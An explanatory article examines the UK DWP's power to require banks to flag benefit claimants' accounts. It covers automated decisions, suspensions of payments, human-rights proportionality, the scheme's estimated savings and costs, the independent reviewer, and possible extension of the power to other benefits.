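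Data protection law used to prohibit solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally permits them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on special category data, which might matter for Employment and Support Allowance because receiving it can reveal something about a person's health.

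If an official approved every recommendation without looking at the case, that might not count as meaningful human involvement. If DWP dropped the promise in its code, it could probably automate some decisions about savings, as long as the software considered the other information on file and claimants had these safeguards. There is no sign that DWP plans to do this. But ORG's warning that the bank power and looser rules on automation could reinforce each other still has some merit, because the main thing preventing this is a code that DWP can revise.

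### Can payments stop during a review?

DWP can suspend a benefit before deciding whether the claimant is still entitled to it. The Social Security Act 1998 allows this when entitlement is in doubt or when a claimant fails to provide information DWP has requested. Sullivan expects that flagged claimants could face either kind of suspension. A claimant cannot appeal against a suspension, but can ask DWP to restart the payments, citing hardship if necessary. They can also challenge it through judicial review, in which a court examines whether DWP acted lawfully.

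The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says it will follow its existing practices on suspensions, which include considering hardship, and will tell people why it has stopped their money. It promises people a chance to respond before it decides on their entitlement, but does not clearly promise one before it suspends payments. Sullivan points out that the 2025 Act does not require DWP to make further enquiries. Denise could therefore lose her income while she looked for documents about her mother's money, even if DWP later agreed that she had been right.

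Sullivan writes that the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) already receives regular reports of long suspensions and of incorrect decisions after Universal Credit reviews. These reports come from a system for collecting problem cases, so they do not show how common such mistakes are. CPAG told MPs in its *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) that the bank checks would lead to more fraud investigations of families who had done nothing wrong, and that losing benefits during an investigation could leave people destitute.

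DWP does not appear to have released any results from the first notices. It has declined to publish the results of the test-and-learn phase separately, saying the phase is the start of the scheme and not a trial. Its annual report and the independent reviewer's yearly report will cover the phase instead. Baroness Sherlock also promised an updated impact assessment within 12 months of the Act becoming law, which made it due by 2 December 2026. That was about five weeks after the reported date of the first notice. DWP aims only to start acting on a flag within about a month, so few of the first cases are likely to have been resolved by the deadline.

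## Is checking accounts without suspicion proportionate and lawful?

The government says the bank checks are lawful, and Baroness Sherlock formally declared the Bill compatible with human rights when it reached the House of Lords. The main dispute is about Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state can interfere with private life only if the interference has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim.

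Critics accept that protecting public money is a legitimate aim, so most of the argument is about proportionality. JUSTICE set out the usual test in its March 2025 evidence to MPs. A court asks whether the measure helps to achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive measure could be used without unacceptably compromising that aim, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

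Article 14 bars discrimination in how people enjoy their other Convention rights. It applies here because the checks affect privacy.

UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. They can also rule that DWP acted unlawfully in sending a particular notice, even if the power to send notices is lawful.

### The government's case

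The government's case starts with the scale of the losses. Overpayments came to £9.5 billion in 2024 to 2025, or 3.3% of all benefit spending, according to DWP's December 2025 press release *Fraudsters face tougher action as Government gains new powers*. DWP cannot use its older power, which requires suspicion, to find people like Denise if nothing in their files looks odd.

Ministers also stress how little information banks send. DWP cannot look inside anyone's account or see what they spend. DWP and Cabinet Office's *European Convention on Human Rights Memorandum*, the government's legal case for the Bill, contrasts the checks with bulk interception, in which intelligence agencies collect huge quantities of communications. Intercepted data can show when, how and with whom someone communicates, whereas a bank flag concerns facts claimants already have to report.

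This argument is strong in Denise's case, because she should have told DWP about her £17,000 anyway. It is weaker for the landlords, appointees and joint account holders whose details a bank may send, since many of them had no duty to tell DWP anything. The government also accepts that Article 8 applies as soon as a bank starts searching, so the checks affect the privacy of people who are never flagged.

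The memorandum relies by analogy on *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom*, an interception case. The government lost that case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, partly because a minister, rather than someone independent of government, had authorised the interception. DWP's notices have a similar weakness, because one of its own senior civil servants approves them. A court might accept this because a bank flag reveals much less than intercepted messages do.

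### How much would the checks save?

DWP's headline saving of £1.5 billion by 2029 to 2030 is for the whole 2025 Act, which also includes new powers to investigate fraud and recover debts. According to Big Brother Watch's evidence to MPs, the government's impact assessment estimates that the bank checks alone will save £900 million over five years and cost £420 million over nine.

Big Brother Watch converted the savings and costs into yearly averages. Savings of £900 million over five years come to £180 million a year, and costs of £420 million over nine years come to about £47 million a year. The difference is about £133 million a year, or 1.4% of the £9.7 billion that Big Brother Watch said was lost each year to fraud and error.

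The arithmetic is correct but could mislead because it uses two different periods. It assumes that costs are spread evenly, although a new system may cost more to set up than to run. If the whole £420 million fell within the first five years, the net saving would be only £96 million a year over that period. But those years include the gradual rollout, so annual savings would probably be higher once every bank had joined.

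A single, longer period is a better guide to a permanent scheme. JUSTICE cited a ten-year net gain of about £2 billion, or £200 million a year, from the same impact assessment. The more recent projection of £1.2 billion in savings over five years gives a similar annual net gain if costs have not changed.

| Basis | Net saving a year | Share of £9.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Big Brother Watch's method | £133 million | 1.4% |
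| Same figures, with all costs in the first five years | £96 million | 1.0% |
| JUSTICE's ten-year figure | £200 million | 2.1% |
| Newer savings figure, with Big Brother Watch's yearly costs | £193 million | 2.0% |

By any of these methods, the checks would recover only a small part of the total loss, but that total includes undeclared earnings and other problems that the banks are not looking for. A fairer measure would be the share of losses from undeclared savings and long absences that the scheme recovers.

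About 9.4 million people receive the three benefits, so a net saving of £133 million to £200 million a year is roughly £14 to £21 per person. For most claimants, a bank will run a test on its own records and report nothing. Whether the saving justifies the search depends on how serious an intrusion that is.

JUSTICE pointed out that £200 million is about a quarter of what DWP loses through its own errors. Big Brother Watch added that benefit underpayments reached a record £4.2 billion in 2023 to 2024. These figures may be good reasons for DWP to reduce its own mistakes, but it could do that and also check bank accounts.

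### Could DWP use something less intrusive?

JUSTICE's main proposal was to require reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or error. It noted that the House of Lords Constitution Committee had recommended a similar limit for the DPDI version. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, raised the same issue in April 2024. Its *Financial monitoring, biometrics and surveillance* (2024) said that DWP could already review accounts where it suspected fraud and that it was "unclear why this new power is needed".

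Requiring suspicion would protect privacy, but it would defeat the purpose of the scheme, which is to find wrong payments that DWP has no other reason to suspect. The legal test does not require a government to choose a milder measure that largely fails to achieve its aim.

It might be better to make more use of data the government already has. Big Brother Watch told MPs that HMRC shares banking data with DWP once a year. If that data showed that Denise had earned £600 in interest, DWP could ask her about it without having a bank search millions of other accounts. The £600 would be only a rough guide to her savings, since it could mean £15,000 at 4% interest or £30,000 at 2%. The data might also arrive months late, while her debt grew.

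DWP replies that it cannot readily get information about savings "in a timely fashion". That is a reasonable objection, but the case for bank checks then depends on how much they would find that the yearly data would miss or show too late. If the difference is small, searching everyone's accounts is harder to justify.

Some of the criticism from 2024 is weaker now because Parliament passed a narrower power. The EHRC feared that officials would misinterpret people's spending habits, but banks now cannot send transaction information. Big Brother Watch's April 2024 legal opinion from Matrix Chambers was also about the DPDI version. It cannot settle whether the 2025 Act is lawful, because the Act has safeguards that the earlier version lacked. However, none of these safeguards requires DWP to suspect anyone.

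During the Lords stages, the government also added a rule that DWP may issue a notice only if it considers it necessary and proportionate. Under its code, DWP may take into account how common the relevant kind of overpayment is, how well earlier notices worked and whether it could get the data another way. It must record how each notice complies with Article 8.

This rule could limit how DWP uses the power. For example, a notice that flagged savings just over £6,000 would catch many more people than one set at £20,000, often over smaller sums, so DWP should need a stronger justification for it. But outsiders cannot properly check DWP's reasoning while the indicators are secret.

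### Do the checks discriminate against disabled people?

JUSTICE cited an equality assessment of the DPDI Bill's version of the checks, which found that 50% of people on benefits were disabled, compared with 28% of UK adults. The checks will therefore affect disabled people more than others, even though the rules do not single them out. This could be indirect discrimination, which is lawful only if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

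The government accepts in its memorandum that disabled people may be more likely to be affected. It argues that any difference in treatment is justified and that catching mistakes early will help some people. It also says that many of the groups critics might compare are not in similar enough positions for Article 14 to apply. This is partly reasonable, because DWP has no benefit payments to check for people who do not claim.

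Like the privacy argument, the discrimination argument therefore depends largely on whether the checks are proportionate. It would be stronger if an indicator wrongly flagged disabled claimants more often than other claimants. JUSTICE complained in March 2025 that the government had not published an equality impact assessment with the new Bill, which made this risk harder for MPs to judge.

### Why did the Information Commissioner become less critical?

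The Information Commissioner responded to both versions of the power. In the second response, *Eligibility Verification Measure in the Public Authorities Bill*, the Commissioner said Labour's changes had "mitigated some concerns" about the first version. The new Bill set tighter limits on what banks could share, specified who was covered and how DWP could use the information, made a code of practice compulsory and created an independent reviewer.

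The Commissioner said that the government ultimately had to decide whether the measure was "necessary, proportionate and fair", and did not declare the new version proportionate. Ministers can fairly cite the response as evidence that the power had improved, but not as a finding that it was lawful.

The Commissioner also asked for more detail in the code, especially about people who are not claimants. DWP's final code explains what happens to information about landlords, appointees and joint account holders. The Commissioner also wanted regular reviews of whether the three benefits were still the right ones to check. The Commissioner expected the independent reviewer to look at this, but it is not on the list of subjects the reviewer must cover.

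### What can the independent reviewer do?

The Work and Pensions Secretary appoints the reviewer through an open recruitment process, which the Commissioner for Public Appointments checks. Each year the reviewer must consider whether DWP and the banks followed the law, whether DWP followed its code, and how well the checks helped identify wrong payments. DWP must provide relevant information on request, and the report must be published and put before Parliament.

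JUSTICE asked for the reviewer to have a right to information, and the government added one in the Lords. JUSTICE also wanted the government to respond to each report by a deadline and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The code says only that the reviewer may make recommendations for the minister "to consider".

The reviewer can examine whether a notice was proportionate, but only afterwards. The first review covers the 12 months from 2 February 2026, when the power began according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). If DWP sent its first notice on 26 October, that review will cover only about 14 weeks of checks.

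Sullivan also points out that the reviewer will not assess the ordinary DWP processes that follow a flag, even though that is when a claimant could lose money. Suppose DWP had good reasons for the notice that flagged Denise but then wrongly suspended her payments. The reviewer could find the notice lawful and useful without examining what happened to her.

Peers tried to fill part of this gap with Lords Amendment 43. According to the Commons debate in Westminster Brief, it would have required the reviewer to assess:

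- the costs to banks;
- whether claimants risked losing their bank accounts;
- how the scheme took account of vulnerable people's needs.

Ministers replied that yearly reports on costs could burden the banks. They also said that nobody should lose an account because of a flag and that DWP already had support for vulnerable people. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the Lords debate, Baroness Sherlock told peers that the reviewer's job was to examine the data-gathering power, not every DWP process.

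Labour MP John McDonnell asked why the government would not require a yearly check for harm. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Debate* (2025), he recalled that it had taken ten years for people to accept the harm caused by the work capability assessment, DWP's test of whether someone is too ill to work. Western answered that requiring notices to be necessary and proportionate would cover McDonnell's concern.

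That answer was only partly convincing. The requirement applies when DWP sends a notice, but much of the possible harm comes later. The burden on banks was a reason to drop the part about costs, but it did not explain why the reviewer need not consider vulnerable claimants.

The Commons rejected the amendment on 5 November 2025 by 268 votes to 80. Lord Vaux, who had proposed it, gave way six days later, which left the reviewer free but not required to investigate harm. He was reassured by the government's view that the reviewer could look at effects on vulnerable people if concerns arose, and by its promise that peers could meet the reviewer.

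### Could the power spread to other benefits?

JUSTICE called ministers' power to extend the checks to other benefits a Henry VIII power, which is a power that lets ministers change an Act without a new Act. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but Parliament normally has to accept or reject them as a whole, and it very rarely rejects them. A vote would make any extension public but might do little to prevent it.

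The State Pension is much better protected, because ministers would need a new Act to include it. The checks would also be less useful for some benefits. Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, has no savings limit, so checking claimants' savings would be pointless, though checking their time abroad could still make sense.

Some MPs were more worried about who might use the power in future. Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party warned Labour that it would not be in government forever and that a more authoritarian successor would inherit the power. Under the current Act, a future government could extend the checks to more benefits, choose stricter indicators and send more notices, but it could not start collecting bank statements.

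The power has narrowed since 2023, but an extension is still plausible if the first checks save money, because DWP could then argue that it had tested the method. An extension to other benefits with savings limits would be easiest to justify.

### Has anyone challenged the power in court?

Sullivan's August 2026 guide explains how claimants can contest benefit decisions but does not mention a court case against the power to check accounts. DWP's claim that the scheme complies with Article 8 is its own assessment rather than a court ruling.

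People may struggle to bring a case because they often will not know that a bank has searched or reported their accounts. The government accepts in its memorandum that they have no direct right of challenge at the time. They can ask DWP or their bank for the data held about them. A claimant whom DWP contacts about a flag would know about it and so be better placed to sue.

A challenge to a particular notice may be more likely to succeed than one to the whole scheme. Courts usually give governments considerable freedom over welfare spending, and the limits on data help DWP's case. But a notice would be harder to defend if it flagged many people over small sums, or if DWP kept using an indicator after finding that most of its flags were wrong.
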